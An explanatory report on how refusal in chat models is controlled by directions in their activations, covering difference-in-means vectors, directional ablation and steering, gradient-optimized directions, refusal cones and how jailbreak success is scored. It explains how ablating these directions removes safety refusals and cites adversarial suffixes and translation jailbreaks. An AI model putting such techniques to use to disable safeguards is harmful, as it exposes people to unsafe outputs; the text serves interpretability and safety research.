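# Cones and subspaces of refusal directions in language models

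## What it means for a direction to control refusal

A refusal direction is a direction in a language model's internal activations along which an edit turns refusals off or on. Companies train chat models to answer ordinary requests and decline harmful ones, usually with a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry". In 2024 a group of interpretability researchers reported that in each of 13 open models, one direction was enough to control refusal. Since 2025 other groups have found more directions that control it, which they have described as cones, as ranked subspaces, or as one dominant direction with several weaker ones. The number of directions and how they relate depend a good deal on what counts as controlling refusal.

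### Activations as vectors

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, keeps a list of numbers for each token position and passes it up through a stack of layers. This running list is the residual stream. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on one position at a time. Both parts read the list and add their output to it:

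x̃ = x + Attention(x and the vectors at earlier positions)

next x = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

Each layer adds to the list instead of overwriting it, so later layers can use what an early layer wrote unless something cancels it. After the last layer, the model turns the list at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

The list of numbers at one position and one layer is an activation. One can treat it as a vector, an arrow in a space with one dimension per number, which means 4,096 dimensions in Llama 3.1 8B. Many researchers suspect that models encode concepts as directions in this space, so that the more strongly a concept is present, the further the activation extends along that concept's direction.

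Cosine similarity is the usual measure of how alike two directions are. It is the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way, −1 when they point opposite ways and 0 when they are orthogonal (at right angles). For example, the vectors (3, 4) and (1, 0) have a dot product of 3 and lengths of 5 and 1, so their cosine similarity is 0.6. In a space of thousands of dimensions, two random vectors are almost always close to orthogonal, with a typical cosine of about 0.016 at 4,096 dimensions. A cosine of 0.2 between two refusal directions is therefore far more overlap than chance would give.

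### The difference in means, ablation and steering

To find a candidate direction, researchers run a model on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones and record the activation at the same layer and position each time. The difference-in-means direction is

r = average activation on harmful prompts − average activation on harmless prompts

Suppose each activation had only two numbers. Two harmful prompts give (2, 11) and (6, 3), which average (4, 7). Two harmless prompts give (2, 1) and (0, 5), which average (1, 3). The difference between these averages is r = (3, 4). Dividing r by its length, 5, gives the unit vector u = (0.6, 0.8). The component of an activation along u is its dot product with u, which is 10 and 6 for the harmful prompts and 2 and 4 for the harmless ones. The two groups separate along this direction, although neither coordinate separates them on its own.

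Directional ablation removes that component and leaves the rest of the activation alone:

x′ = x − (u · x) u

The harmful activation (2, 11) has a component of 10 along u, so ablation subtracts (6, 8) and leaves (−4, 3), which is orthogonal to u. Ablation reduces the component along u to zero for every activation.

Steering adds a multiple of the direction, or subtracts it:

x′ = x + αu

Setting α = 5 adds r at full length, which moves the harmless activation (2, 1) to (5, 5). Its component along u rises from 2 to 7, into the range of the harmful prompts. Subtracting r moves the harmful activation (6, 3) to (3, −1), whose component along u is 1. Steering shifts all activations equally, so it preserves the differences between prompts, whereas ablation erases those along u. Steering usually acts at one layer, but ablation usually acts at every layer because a later layer could otherwise write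 the direction back in.

These formulas are still standard, but the prompts used to compute the averages vary. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), a study of Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, contrasts prompts that the model refused with prompts that it did not, rather than harmful prompts with harmless ones. The two contrasts give different vectors when a model answers harmful requests or refuses harmless ones, but both vectors are called the "refusal direction".

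### One direction in each of thirteen models

Later work extends or disputes a result from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), published in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. The group first looked for a refusal circuit, the set of neurons and attention heads that together produce refusals, but found only its rough outline. In a post previewing the paper, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, they proposed a simpler hypothesis, that many different harmful prompts produce the same intermediate feature, and that this feature puts the model into a refusing mode once it is in the residual stream. If so, erasing the feature should block refusal and injecting it should cause refusal.

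They tested this on 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. For each model, they computed difference-in-means vectors at every layer and at several positions near the end of the prompt. They kept the vector that best suppressed and induced refusal on separate validation prompts while changing little else. They tested ablation on 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a public test set, and steering on 100 harmless instructions from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary requests.

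Both predictions held across the models. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all the harmful instructions. Ablating the direction made them refuse less often and give unsafe answers. Adding the direction made them refuse harmless requests too. For example, when asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B refused, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

An intervention that broke the models would also have stopped them from refusing, so Arditi and colleagues tested the models' general ability. Scores on tests of knowledge, science questions and arithmetic stayed within the 99% confidence intervals of the originals for all models but Qwen 7B and Yi 34B. But accuracy fell consistently on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. For Llama 3 70B, it fell from 61.8% to 59.5%. TruthfulQA's questions touch on misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracy theories,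 which may be similar enough to refused topics for the ablation to affect the answers.

Other evidence involved no editing of activations. Some nonsense strings get a model to comply with a harmful request when they are appended to it. In Qwen 1.8B, one such string lowered the cosine similarity between the activations and the refusal direction to roughly the level of harmless prompts, while random strings of the same length left it high. This suggests that the direction plays a role in refusal when the model runs normally, though the evidence comes from one string in one model.

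"Mediated by a single direction" is a claim about interventions. It means that each model has a direction that suppresses refusal of harmful requests when ablated and induces refusal of harmless ones when added. This report uses "mediate" in that sense from here on. The paper made no claim about what the direction represents, which could be refusal, "harm", "danger", or something people have no word for. The yoga answer, with its invented hazards, fits "danger" quite well, but it is only one example. The paper also didn't explain how a model computes the direction from a prompt, or how later layers turn it into the words of a refusal. The group called the work an "existence proof" and expected that better ways of extracting the direction would be found. The project's supervisor later wrote that the finding had not seemed a big deal at the time, because it was already standard wisdom that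 most concepts are single directions.

The post also reports a principal component analysis, which finds the axes along which a set of vectors varies most. Harmful and harmless prompts separated along the first axis alone, which the post presents as strong evidence that refusal occupies a one-dimensional subspace. The separation is good evidence that the largest difference between the two sets of prompts lies along one axis. But the analysis would miss a direction along which activations hardly vary from prompt to prompt, and such a direction could still change the model's behaviour when someone pushes activations along it.

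The experiments did not search for a second direction that works. The selection step compared many candidates per model and kept the best one, so it doesn't show how many of the others would also have passed. The paper calls its direction both necessary and sufficient for refusal, but this doesn't rule out others, since more than one direction can be necessary. Simple geometry makes it likely that others exist, because a direction that overlaps with r has part of its effect. In the two-dimensional example, (1, 0) has a cosine of 0.6 with r. Adding 5 units of it to the harmless activation (2, 1) gives (7, 1), which raises the component along u from 2 to 5.

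Changing a model's activations along one direction does not change their component along an orthogonal direction at the same layer. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner et al., 2025) showed that orthogonal directions are still not necessarily independent, because later layers are non-linear and can turn a change along one into a change along the other. The paper also found cones of directions, built on orthogonal basis vectors, in which every direction mediates refusal.

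### Three meanings of "multi-dimensional refusal"

Saying that many directions control refusal can mean that each one works alone. A refusal cone is the clearest case. It consists of all non-negative combinations of a few orthogonal basis vectors, and any of these combinations can control refusal. The existence of a cone is little evidence of how many mechanisms the model contains. Imagine a model that refuses whenever one weighted sum of the numbers in its activation passes a threshold. Adding enough of any vector at an acute angle to the weights would push the sum past the threshold and cause a refusal. Half of all directions would then induce refusal, even though the model makes only one decision.

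In a stricter sense, a set of directions controls refusal if refusal disappears only when all of them are ablated together. A model that refused when either of two components was high would behave this way, because ablating one would leave the other to trigger refusal. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) measures this with "steering dimensionality", the smallest number of directions that reliably controls a behaviour. Control improves up to that number and levels off beyond it. The measure requires success both at adding the directions, which tests whether they are sufficient to produce refusal, and at ablating them, which tests whether they are necessary for it.

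For refusals that come from safety training, a single direction did nearly all that larger sets could do in both Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In the same study, though, different extraction methods gave directions that worked about equally well. Refusal was therefore one-dimensional in the strict sense that one direction was nearly enough, but multi-dimensional in the looser sense that several directions each worked. It is less clear how different those directions were. One of the methods reduces to the difference in means when it extracts a single direction, and a second tends to give a similar direction when the average difference is large compared with the scatter around it. The remaining method, principal component analysis, subtracts the average first, so it is the most likely of the three to find a different direction. It worked on the Qwen model, but only the other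 two methods gave effective control on the Llama model.

Wang and colleagues also studied refusals unrelated to harm, where an instruction tells the model to refuse every request, including one to compare nuclear fission with fusion. Ablating even five directions failed to remove these refusals. It had little effect on the Llama model, and on the Qwen model it changed the behaviour but made the text less coherent. Ablating the directions for safety refusals also did little to stop the instructed ones. The difference between the two kinds of refusal seems well supported, at least for these two small models. There is weaker support for concluding that instructed refusal needs more than five dimensions, because the extraction methods may have caused the failure.

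In later studies, a refusal subspace is the set of all linear combinations of a few directions linked to refusal, including those with negative coefficients. Some directions in the subspace may not mediate refusal, so finding a three-dimensional subspace is different from finding a three-dimensional cone.

Finally, the phrase can refer to several features that contribute to one decision. A model might track whether a request concerns weapons, whether it asks for instructions and whether it is framed as fiction, and combine these before it refuses or complies. Removing one feature would then stop refusals on some prompts but not others. Zhao and colleagues (2025), as summarised in *Minionese* (2026), a study of multilingual safety, found a direction for harmfulness at the tokens of the instruction and a separate one for refusal at the tokens that follow it. A jailbreak, meaning any trick that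 gets a model past its refusals, can suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. Calling both of them refusal directions would confuse how the model represents a request with how it responds. A study of Llama 3.1 8B reports directions tied to role-play or hypothetical framing, which may also be features that contribute to the decision to refuse.

### How studies score refusal

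All these findings depend on classifying each response as a refusal or not. The simplest method is phrase matching, which counts a response as a refusal if it contains "I'm sorry", "As an AI" or another phrase from a list. Arditi and colleagues used this method for their refusal score. Because a response without any of these phrases can still be nonsense, they added a safety score, for which Llama Guard 2, a model that Meta trained to detect harmful content, labelled each response safe or unsafe.

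Studies of jailbreaks usually report an attack success rate (ASR), the share or average score of harmful requests that the model answers, as graded by a judge model. Judges differ in what they reward. The classifier that comes with HarmBench, another public test set, gives a yes or a no. StrongREJECT, which Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, introduced, gives a number between 0 and 1:

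score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

"Refused" is 1 or 0, while specificity and convincingness are rated from 1 to 5 and rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A response rated 4 for specificity and 2 for convincingness gets 0.75 and 0.25, which average to a score of 0.5. A yes-or-no judge would have to call the same response a success or a failure. An average of 50% across many requests can come from full answers to half of them or from answers to all of them that each score 0.5.

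Phrase matching tends to score responses too high. Souly and colleagues compared automated scores with five people's ratings of 1,361 responses. On a scale from 0 to 1, phrase matching was 0.48 too high on average, while the two versions of StrongREJECT were within about 0.02 of the human ratings on average. The gap comes from responses that neither refuse nor help. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) report an extreme case in which an attack that translates requests into languages such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic succeeded 96.0% of the time under phrase matching and 2.7% under a judge with StrongREJECT's criteria. On one of the three models, 31 of the 50 responses they reviewed just translated the request back into English.

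Interventions on activations carry the same risk, because a model pushed too far produces broken text, which contains no apologies. Wang and colleagues guard against this by counting a response only if it is also coherent. On the Qwen model, their ablation score fell once they removed three or more directions, as the outputs became less coherent. Phrase matching would probably have counted the same outputs as successes.

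Better judges reduce the problem without ending it. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, ran six of them on 400 responses with human labels. The rubric version of StrongREJECT agreed with people on 89.5% and the HarmBench classifier on 88.3%. An error rate of one in ten would do little harm if it fell evenly on everything under comparison, but it need not. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write the expected ASR as

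expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where α is the true success rate, TPR (the true positive rate) is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR (the false positive rate) is the share of failures that it wrongly passes. Take two models that both truly comply half the time, and a judge that is 80% accurate on each. If it has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3 on one model, the reported rate is 60%. With 0.76 and 0.16 on the other, it is 46%. The models look 14 points apart and are identical.

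The number of attempts also affects the measured success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a published comparison in which one method was scored on the best of 392 responses per request and the other on a single response. A request that succeeds 1% of the time on a single try has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. Studies of refusal directions mostly avoid this problem, since Arditi and colleagues and Wollschläger and colleagues both generate one response per request by always choosing the most likely next token.

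The attack success rate (ASR) can depend on the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request. Arditi and colleagues ablated the refusal direction by editing the model's weights, which has the same effect as ablating it while the model runs. For Llama 2 7B, the ASR according to the HarmBench classifier was 22.6% with the default system prompt and 79.9% without it. For Qwen 7B, it was 79.2% with the system prompt and 74.8% without it. A reader who saw only the results with the system prompt might conclude that the refusal direction matters much less in Llama 2 than in Qwen.

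Comparisons within one study, with the same requests and the same judge, are more reliable than comparisons across studies, even when the test set is the same. Arditi et al. (2024) and Wollschläger et al. (2025) both measure ablation on JailbreakBench, but Arditi et al. report the share of responses that Llama Guard 2 classifies as safe, while Wollschläger et al. report StrongREJECT scores from a small model trained to assign them. A safety score of 0.3 in the first study would therefore not indicate the same amount of compliance as an attack success rate of 70% in the second.

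## Refusal directions found by gradient descent

The difference in means comes from comparing a model's activations on two sets of prompts. Wollschläger and colleagues instead searched for directions based on how they affect what the model writes. They presented this method, refusal direction optimization, at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025. It starts with a random direction and computes a loss, which measures how badly that direction controls refusal. Gradient descent then makes many small changes to the direction to reduce the loss, while the model's weights stay fixed.

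### Two properties and three losses

The method looks for a direction with two properties, monotonic scaling and surgical ablation. Monotonic scaling means that adding more of the direction makes the model steadily more likely to refuse, and subtracting more makes it steadily less likely to. Surgical ablation means that removing the direction makes the model answer harmful requests it used to refuse, without changing its behaviour on harmless requests.

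Gradient descent needs a single number to reduce, so the group expressed these properties as three losses and added them up:

total loss = a × ablation loss + b × addition loss + c × retention loss

The weights a, b and c set how much each term counts. For the ablation loss, the direction is ablated while the model processes a harmful prompt, and the loss is low if the model assigns high probability to a target text that answers the request. For the addition loss, the direction is added while the model processes a harmless prompt, and the target text is a refusal. Both use cross-entropy, the average of −log p over the target's tokens, where p is the model's probability for each token. A token with a probability of 0.5 contributes 0.69, and one with a probability of 0.9 contributes 0.11.

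The retention loss covers the second half of surgical ablation. The model reads a harmless prompt twice, once normally and once with the direction ablated, and the loss measures how much its predictions change. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the sum over possible tokens of p × log(p/q), where p is the token's normal probability and q is its probability under ablation. If the model normally gives two tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence is 0 when ablation leaves them unchanged and about 0.09 when it shifts them to 0.6 and 0.4.

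These losses only partly enforce monotonic scaling. The addition loss tests a single strength, so it does not require refusals to rise steadily up to that strength. No loss term involves subtraction, yet subtracting the trained direction suppressed refusal in all seven models tested. This is fair evidence that adding the direction increases refusal and subtracting it reduces refusal.

The group also tested whether all the loss terms were necessary. In Llama 3 8B, directions trained with both the ablation and addition losses had an ASR above 80% under ablation, across a wide range of relative weights. Training on the addition loss alone gave an ASR of about 20%. A direction can therefore be good at causing refusals when added, even if the model can refuse without it. This fits the geometric argument that a great many directions should induce refusal, and it makes ablation the harder test.

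Up to a point, increasing the weight of the retention loss in Qwen 2.5 3B reduced the damage to benchmark scores and lowered the attack success rate (ASR) only slightly. Beyond that point, the ASR fell sharply. Some of the side effects of ablation were therefore avoidable in this model.

### Why an average can miss the best direction

An average reflects every difference between the harmful and harmless prompts, including topic, wording and length, whether or not the model uses it to decide on a refusal. In *One-shot Optimized Steering Vectors Mediate Safety-relevant Behaviors in LLMs*, Dunefsky and Cohan argue for optimizing steering vectors directly, partly because contrasting sets of prompts may capture spurious correlations.

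The earlier two-number example shows how this could matter. The harmful prompts averaged (4, 7) and the harmless ones (1, 3), which gave the unit vector u = (0.6, 0.8). Suppose that later layers refuse whenever the first number is above 2.5, and use the second number only to track the topic. Ablating u turns both averages into (−0.8, 0.6), which stops the refusal but also removes most of the information about the topic. Ablating (1, 0) instead turns the averages into (0, 7) and (0, 3), which also stops the refusal but leaves the topic intact. The vector u points partly along the second number because the prompts differ there too, but gradient descent on the loss would lead to (1, 0).

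In a real model, the later layers are non-linear and nobody knows in advance which components they use. Gradient descent handles this by calculating how a small change to the direction would pass through those layers and affect the output.

The two methods are more similar than they sound, because Arditi and colleagues also chose their final vector by its effect, using three scores that correspond closely to the three losses. But they chose from at most a few hundred difference-in-means vectors, whereas gradient descent can reach any direction in the space. A set that small may contain few usable vectors. For Qwen 2.5 7B, Wollschläger and colleagues found only one difference-in-means candidate that both induced refusal and had acceptably small side effects.

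Some evidence favours the mean difference. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) gives a theoretical argument that it is the optimal steering vector. On every dataset in that study, it beat principal component analysis and a classifier trained to tell the two sets of activations apart. All three methods use only the activations, not the model's output, so the result doesn't show how the mean difference compares with a direction optimized on the output.

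Wollschläger and colleagues do not state the cosine similarity between their basic optimized direction and the difference in means, but a study of another behaviour suggests that the angle between the two could be large. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) steered three models to mention in their written reasoning a hint that the prompt contained. Their optimized vectors were almost orthogonal to the difference-in-means ones, with cosines between −0.04 and 0.04, and they described the effects as comparable. But they measured these cosines in a setting where steering hardly worked, and two vectors that both have very little effect will look comparable whatever the angle between them. Even in the largest model, the difference-in-means vector raised the share of responses that mentioned the hint by only 6 percentage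 points, with a margin of error of 9.

### Results on seven models

Wollschläger and colleagues compared the two methods on two Gemma 2 models, Llama 3 8B and four Qwen 2.5 models. To keep the comparison fair, they trained each optimized direction at the layer the difference in means came from, and added or subtracted it at the same length as the difference in means. The table shows the percentage ASR on JailbreakBench under ablation and the accuracy on TruthfulQA.

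| Model | ASR, difference in means | ASR, optimized | TruthfulQA, no ablation | TruthfulQA, difference in means | TruthfulQA, optimized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 78.6 | 79.9 | 55.8 | 47.8 | 51.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 79.1 | 76.8 | 61.1 | 52.8 | 56.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 79.7 | 80.3 | 52.8 | 48.7 | 51.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 53.1 | 53.5 | 46.5 | 42.9 | 44.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 68.5 | 67.6 | 57.2 | 54.2 | 54.5 |
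| Qwen 2.5 7B | 69.2 | 69.3 | 63.1 | 58.7 | 60.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 76.2 | 75.7 | 70.8 | 63.3 | 67.9 |

Ablating either direction suppressed refusal about equally well. The optimized one scored higher on four models and lower on three, and the largest gap was 2.3 points. JailbreakBench has only 100 requests, so gaps this small mean little. Without intervention, the ASR was below 10% on every model.

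The optimized direction had a clearer lead over the difference in means when the group subtracted it instead. On JailbreakBench its ASR was 4 points higher on average, with gains of 10 points on Qwen 2.5 1.5B and 9 on Qwen 2.5 14B. The average lead shrank to about 1 point on SORRY-Bench, another set of harmful requests, and almost to nothing on StrongREJECT's requests. On the latter, the optimized direction did 7 points worse on Gemma 2 9B and 8 points worse on Qwen 2.5 3B. The gains on the 1.5B and 14B models appeared on all three sets, so they are probably real, but it is doubtful that the optimized direction is better for subtraction overall. For most of the models, adding the optimized direction to harmless prompts induced refusal slightly more often than adding the difference in means did.

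In *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, Winninger (2026) reran the comparison on Qwen 2.5 7B and three Qwen 3 models, which reason at length before they answer. On three of the four, ablating a single optimized direction again did about as well as ablating the difference in means. On Qwen 3 8B, the ASR was 23% for the optimized direction and 7% for the difference in means. Both are low, but the gap suggests that the methods may perform differently in models where the difference in means works badly. It already worked well in the original seven models, which left less room for improvement.

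The side effects differed more. Ablating the difference in means lowered TruthfulQA accuracy in all seven models, by 5.6 points on average, while ablating the optimized direction lowered it by an average of 3.1 points. The drop was smaller with the optimized direction in every model, though only by 0.3 points in Qwen 2.5 3B. This is the best evidence that the two methods find different directions, since ablating the same direction would have had the same effect on accuracy.

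The TruthfulQA scores are harder to interpret. One question asks why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships. Arditi and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B normally rejects the premise, but that after they ablated the difference-in-means direction, it listed reasons why governments might hide the truth. Correcting a question is somewhat similar to refusing it, and a model may use some of the same mechanisms for both. The optimized direction may overlap less with whatever makes a model reject a false premise, although nobody has tested this.

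Results on other benchmarks are more mixed. The group tested general knowledge (MMLU), science questions (ARC) and school mathematics (GSM8K), across 21 combinations of model and benchmark. In five of them, the optimized direction moved the score further from its original value than the difference in means did. For Gemma 2 2B, MMLU fell from 30.5 to 29.3 with the optimized direction and to 30.3 with the difference in means. For Qwen 2.5 3B, ARC fell from 42.8 to 41.6 with the optimized direction and to 42.7 with the difference in means, and GSM8K also fell further. The paper's summary of side effects omits this model, though its full results include it. In the other two cases, both on GSM8K, the optimized direction raised the score, from 63.5 to 66.2 for Llama 3 8B and by a fraction of a point for Gemma 2 9B. Most of these changes are around a point or less, so the evidence for smaller side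 effects comes mostly from TruthfulQA.

The group also measured over-refusal, where a model turns down harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. They added each direction at a range of strengths and recorded how often the model refused harmful requests from SORRY-Bench and harmless ones from XSTest, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. At any given rate of over-refusal, adding the optimized direction made the model refuse at least as many harmful requests as adding the difference in means did, and usually more. This would help a developer who wanted to make a model more cautious. But they ran the test only on Gemma 2 2B, so it is unclear whether the advantage holds for other models.

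### What the training targets restrict

The ablation and addition losses need target texts, which Wollschläger and colleagues produced with the difference-in-means direction. They ablated it to get answers to harmful requests and added it to get refusals of harmless ones. They used each model's own outputs because models phrase answers and refusals differently, and a target in another model's style would be hard to match. They note that any effective attack could have supplied the answers.

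Still, the optimized direction learned to reproduce behaviour that the difference in means had already caused, which makes the similar ASRs less surprising. If ablating the difference in means left a model giving vague or evasive answers to some requests, the optimized direction would have learned from those answers too. The comparison therefore can't show how well gradient descent would do without a working refusal direction to start from, or whether a much more effective direction exists.

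The targets allow the two directions to differ, because the losses depend only on the output and the search starts from a random direction. It can settle on any direction that leads to similar text. The targets also don't explain the smaller side effects, since the retention loss compares the model with its own normal behaviour on harmless prompts, and TruthfulQA was not used in training. Unsurprisingly, a method that penalizes side effects has fewer of them, but the result also shows that much of the damage from ablating the average can be avoided while still suppressing refusal.

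The targets also cover only about the first sentence of each response. A direction could match them by changing how a model begins its reply, without affecting whether it stops partway through. The evaluation partly guards against this, because the judge scored much longer responses.

The same targets matter more when searching for many directions. Wollschläger and colleagues used them for every direction in the paper, including those in the refusal cones and those required to be orthogonal to the difference in means or independent of it. They list this as a limitation because it may keep the method from finding fully distinct mechanisms. For example, a direction that makes a model redirect the user to a safer topic instead of apologizing, or answer in a different style, could control refusal but score badly on the losses because the text would not match the targets. When a search stops finding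 new directions, there may therefore still be other ways of controlling refusal that do not produce these particular texts. The group suggests using more varied targets, or replacing them with reinforcement learning, in which a judge model would reward any response that has the desired effect, whatever its wording.

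## Cones of refusal directions in Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5

A loss that can score one direction can score any number of them, so gradient descent can also search for a region of the residual stream in which every direction controls refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues ran this search on Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models and reported refusal cones of up to five dimensions in all of them. The meaning of that number depends on the shape they searched for and on how many weak directions a cone may contain.

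### The shape of a refusal cone

An N-dimensional refusal cone contains every direction of the form

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, where each λ ≥ 0 and at least one λ > 0

The basis vectors b₁ to b_N have length 1 and are orthogonal to one another. A cone counts as a refusal cone only if every direction r in it mediates refusal. In two dimensions, the cone is the quarter of a plane between two perpendicular basis vectors. In three, it is shaped like the corner of a room, spreading out from the point where two walls meet the floor. It is called a polyhedral cone because its sides are flat. The basis vectors lie along its edges, and an equal mixture of them gives its central direction. The cone extends infinitely, but only limited lengths are usable because adding too much of any direction ruins the model's text.

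The coefficients cannot be negative because the opposite of a refusal direction has the opposite effect. If adding b₁ makes a model refuse, adding −b₁ should make it comply. As the direction rotates gradually from b₁ to −b₁, its effect must pass through zero. A subspace contains every direction in that rotation, so it always includes directions that do not mediate refusal. A cone can exclude them. In two dimensions it fills a quarter of the subspace that its basis spans, and in five dimensions it fills 1/32.

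Requiring orthogonality prevents the search from returning five near-copies of one good direction and counting them as five dimensions. Because the edges are all at right angles to each other, every cone of a given dimension has the same shape, and cones with more dimensions are wider. In N dimensions, the angle between the central direction and each edge has a cosine of 1/√N, so it is 45° in two dimensions, 60° in four and about 63° in five.

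This fixed shape also affects what the dimension measures. Suppose the directions that mediate refusal were exactly those within 44° of a particular vector. They would span all of the thousands of dimensions of the residual stream, but no two would be at right angles, because they could be at most 88° apart. The largest refusal cone they could form would therefore be one-dimensional. A cone's dimension indicates how far apart directions can spread and still mediate refusal, rather than how many dimensions those directions occupy.

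A five-dimensional cone spans a small fraction of the residual stream's dimensions, about 0.3% of the 1,536 in Qwen 2.5 1.5B and about 0.1% of the 5,120 in Qwen 2.5 14B.

### How the search works

The search starts from a random set of orthogonal basis vectors. At each step, it draws random directions from the cone between them and computes the loss used in the single-direction search for each one. It averages these losses and adds the average loss of the basis vectors. Gradient descent then adjusts the basis to lower the total.

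After each adjustment, the basis vectors are no longer exactly perpendicular. Gram–Schmidt orthogonalization corrects this. It keeps b₁, subtracts from b₂ its component along b₁, subtracts from b₃ its components along b₁ and the new b₂, and so on. It then rescales each result to length 1. For example, if b₁ is (1, 0) and b₂ has drifted to (0.6, 0.8), subtracting the component along b₁ leaves (0, 0.8), which is rescaled to (0, 1).

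The random directions also have to cover the cone evenly. Wollschläger and colleagues sampled uniformly by angle, so that equal parts of the cone received equal numbers of samples on average. Mixing the basis vectors with random positive weights that sum to 1, then rescaling the result, is a simple alternative, but it favours the edges. In two dimensions, it would put 42% of the directions within 15° of an edge, although that zone makes up only a third of the cone.

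At the end of training, the procedure selected a basis in which every vector mediated refusal. If there was none, it selected the basis whose samples best suppressed refusal when ablated. It therefore always returned a cone-shaped set, even when some of the basis vectors did not mediate refusal.

### Why the edges fail first

The group gave the basis vectors their own loss term because the edges of a cone tend to stop working before its interior does. In a simple model that may explain this, refusal depends only on the activation's component along a unit vector w at the centre of the cone, and a harmful prompt produces the activation 10w. If another unit vector r has cosine c with w, the activation's component along r is 10c. Ablating r subtracts 10c × r, which reduces the component along w by 10c² and so removes a fraction c² of the refusal signal.

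| Dimensions of the cone | Angle from centre to edge | Signal removed by ablating the centre | Signal removed by ablating an edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45° | 100% | 50% |
| 3 | 55° | 100% | 33% |
| 4 | 60° | 100% | 25% |
| 5 | 63° | 100% | 20% |

As with single directions, adding a direction requires less accuracy than ablating one. An edge of the five-dimensional cone has a cosine of 0.45 with w, so adding it gives 45% of the effect of adding w itself, and adding a larger multiple could make up the difference. Ablation can't be scaled up in the same way because it already removes the whole component along r.

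The Qwen 2.5 results fit this pattern. Most directions from the cones induced refusal when Wollschläger and colleagues added them to harmless prompts, even in the high-dimensional cones, but ablation became less reliable in those cones. The models would seem to have larger cones if judged by addition alone, but a direction must work under both addition and ablation to mediate refusal, so ablation limits the size of the cones.

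The simple model also predicts that the weakest directions get worse faster than typical ones as the cone gains dimensions. From two to five dimensions, the cosine between the centre and an edge falls from 0.71 to 0.45, while the average cosine between the centre and a direction drawn at random from the cone falls only from 0.90 to 0.84. Real models are not linear, and a real cone may have no single w at its centre, so we need separate evidence to tell whether its directions act through one mechanism or several.

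### Results for cones of up to five dimensions

The group trained cones of increasing dimension for each model, with the same prompts and judge as before. They then sampled 256 directions from each cone, ablated them one at a time and recorded the attack success rate (ASR) for each direction. Their box plots show the spread of the 256 rates for each cone.

In the Qwen 2.5 family, the lower end of the ASR spread fell considerably at every model size as the cone's dimension grew. More of the sampled directions had a low ASR, and the decline was faster in the smaller models. For Gemma 2 2B, the group also varied how much of each direction they added and compared the resulting refusal scores with those for the difference in means. They took the results as confirmation that the directions in the cone have the properties they had required of a single refusal direction. But the comparison used the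 mean and standard deviation over 64 sampled directions, which could hide a few that failed.

Gemma 2 2B also makes the headline claim hard to interpret. Its weakest samples performed much worse at five dimensions, so the researchers used the four-dimensional cone in a later experiment. They also tried several directions from a cone on each request and kept the most successful one. The attack success rate from this procedure rose with the cone's dimension but levelled off at four, which they explained by suggesting that the model probably does not support a larger refusal cone.

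This conflicts with the claim that all tested models have cones of up to five dimensions, unless "cone" is being used in two senses. Many directions in Gemma 2 2B's five-dimensional cone may still suppress refusal, which would justify calling it a cone in a looser sense. Under the formal definition, in which every direction has to work, the evidence for this model supports at most four dimensions.

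### When a cone counts as found

The obvious remedy is a cut-off, such as requiring every sampled direction to reach a certain ASR, but Wollschläger and colleagues did not set one. With a cut-off of 50%, directions in the cone for Qwen 2.5 1.5B could fall only 3.5 points below the ASR of that model's single optimized direction, while those for Qwen 2.5 14B could fall more than 25 points below. A cut-off relative to each model's best single direction would be fairer, because a small model may lose points on StrongREJECT for poor answers even when it doesn't refuse. The most lenient rule would require only a higher ASR than with no intervention, but that ASR was below 10%, so a direction that left most refusals in place could pass.

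Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025) adapted the search to truthfulness in *From Directions to Cones*, and their results show how much this choice matters. They gave models simple statements such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris", forced them to answer yes or no, and counted how often ablation changed a correct answer into a wrong one. The table shows this switching rate as a percentage, averaged over 64 directions sampled from each cone. The one-dimensional column uses the difference in means.

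| Model | 1 dimension | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 100 | 100 | 53.7 | 43.1 | 27.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 97.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 98.6 | 45.1 | 67.2 | 78.9 | 65.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 100 |

The choice of cut-off hardly affects the results for Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and Yu and colleagues reasonably conclude that both have a truth cone of at least five dimensions. For Gemma 2 2B, the cone has two dimensions at a 90% cut-off and three at 50%. The 50% cut-off is a weak test in this experiment, because a model that was only guessing after ablation would get about half the statements wrong.

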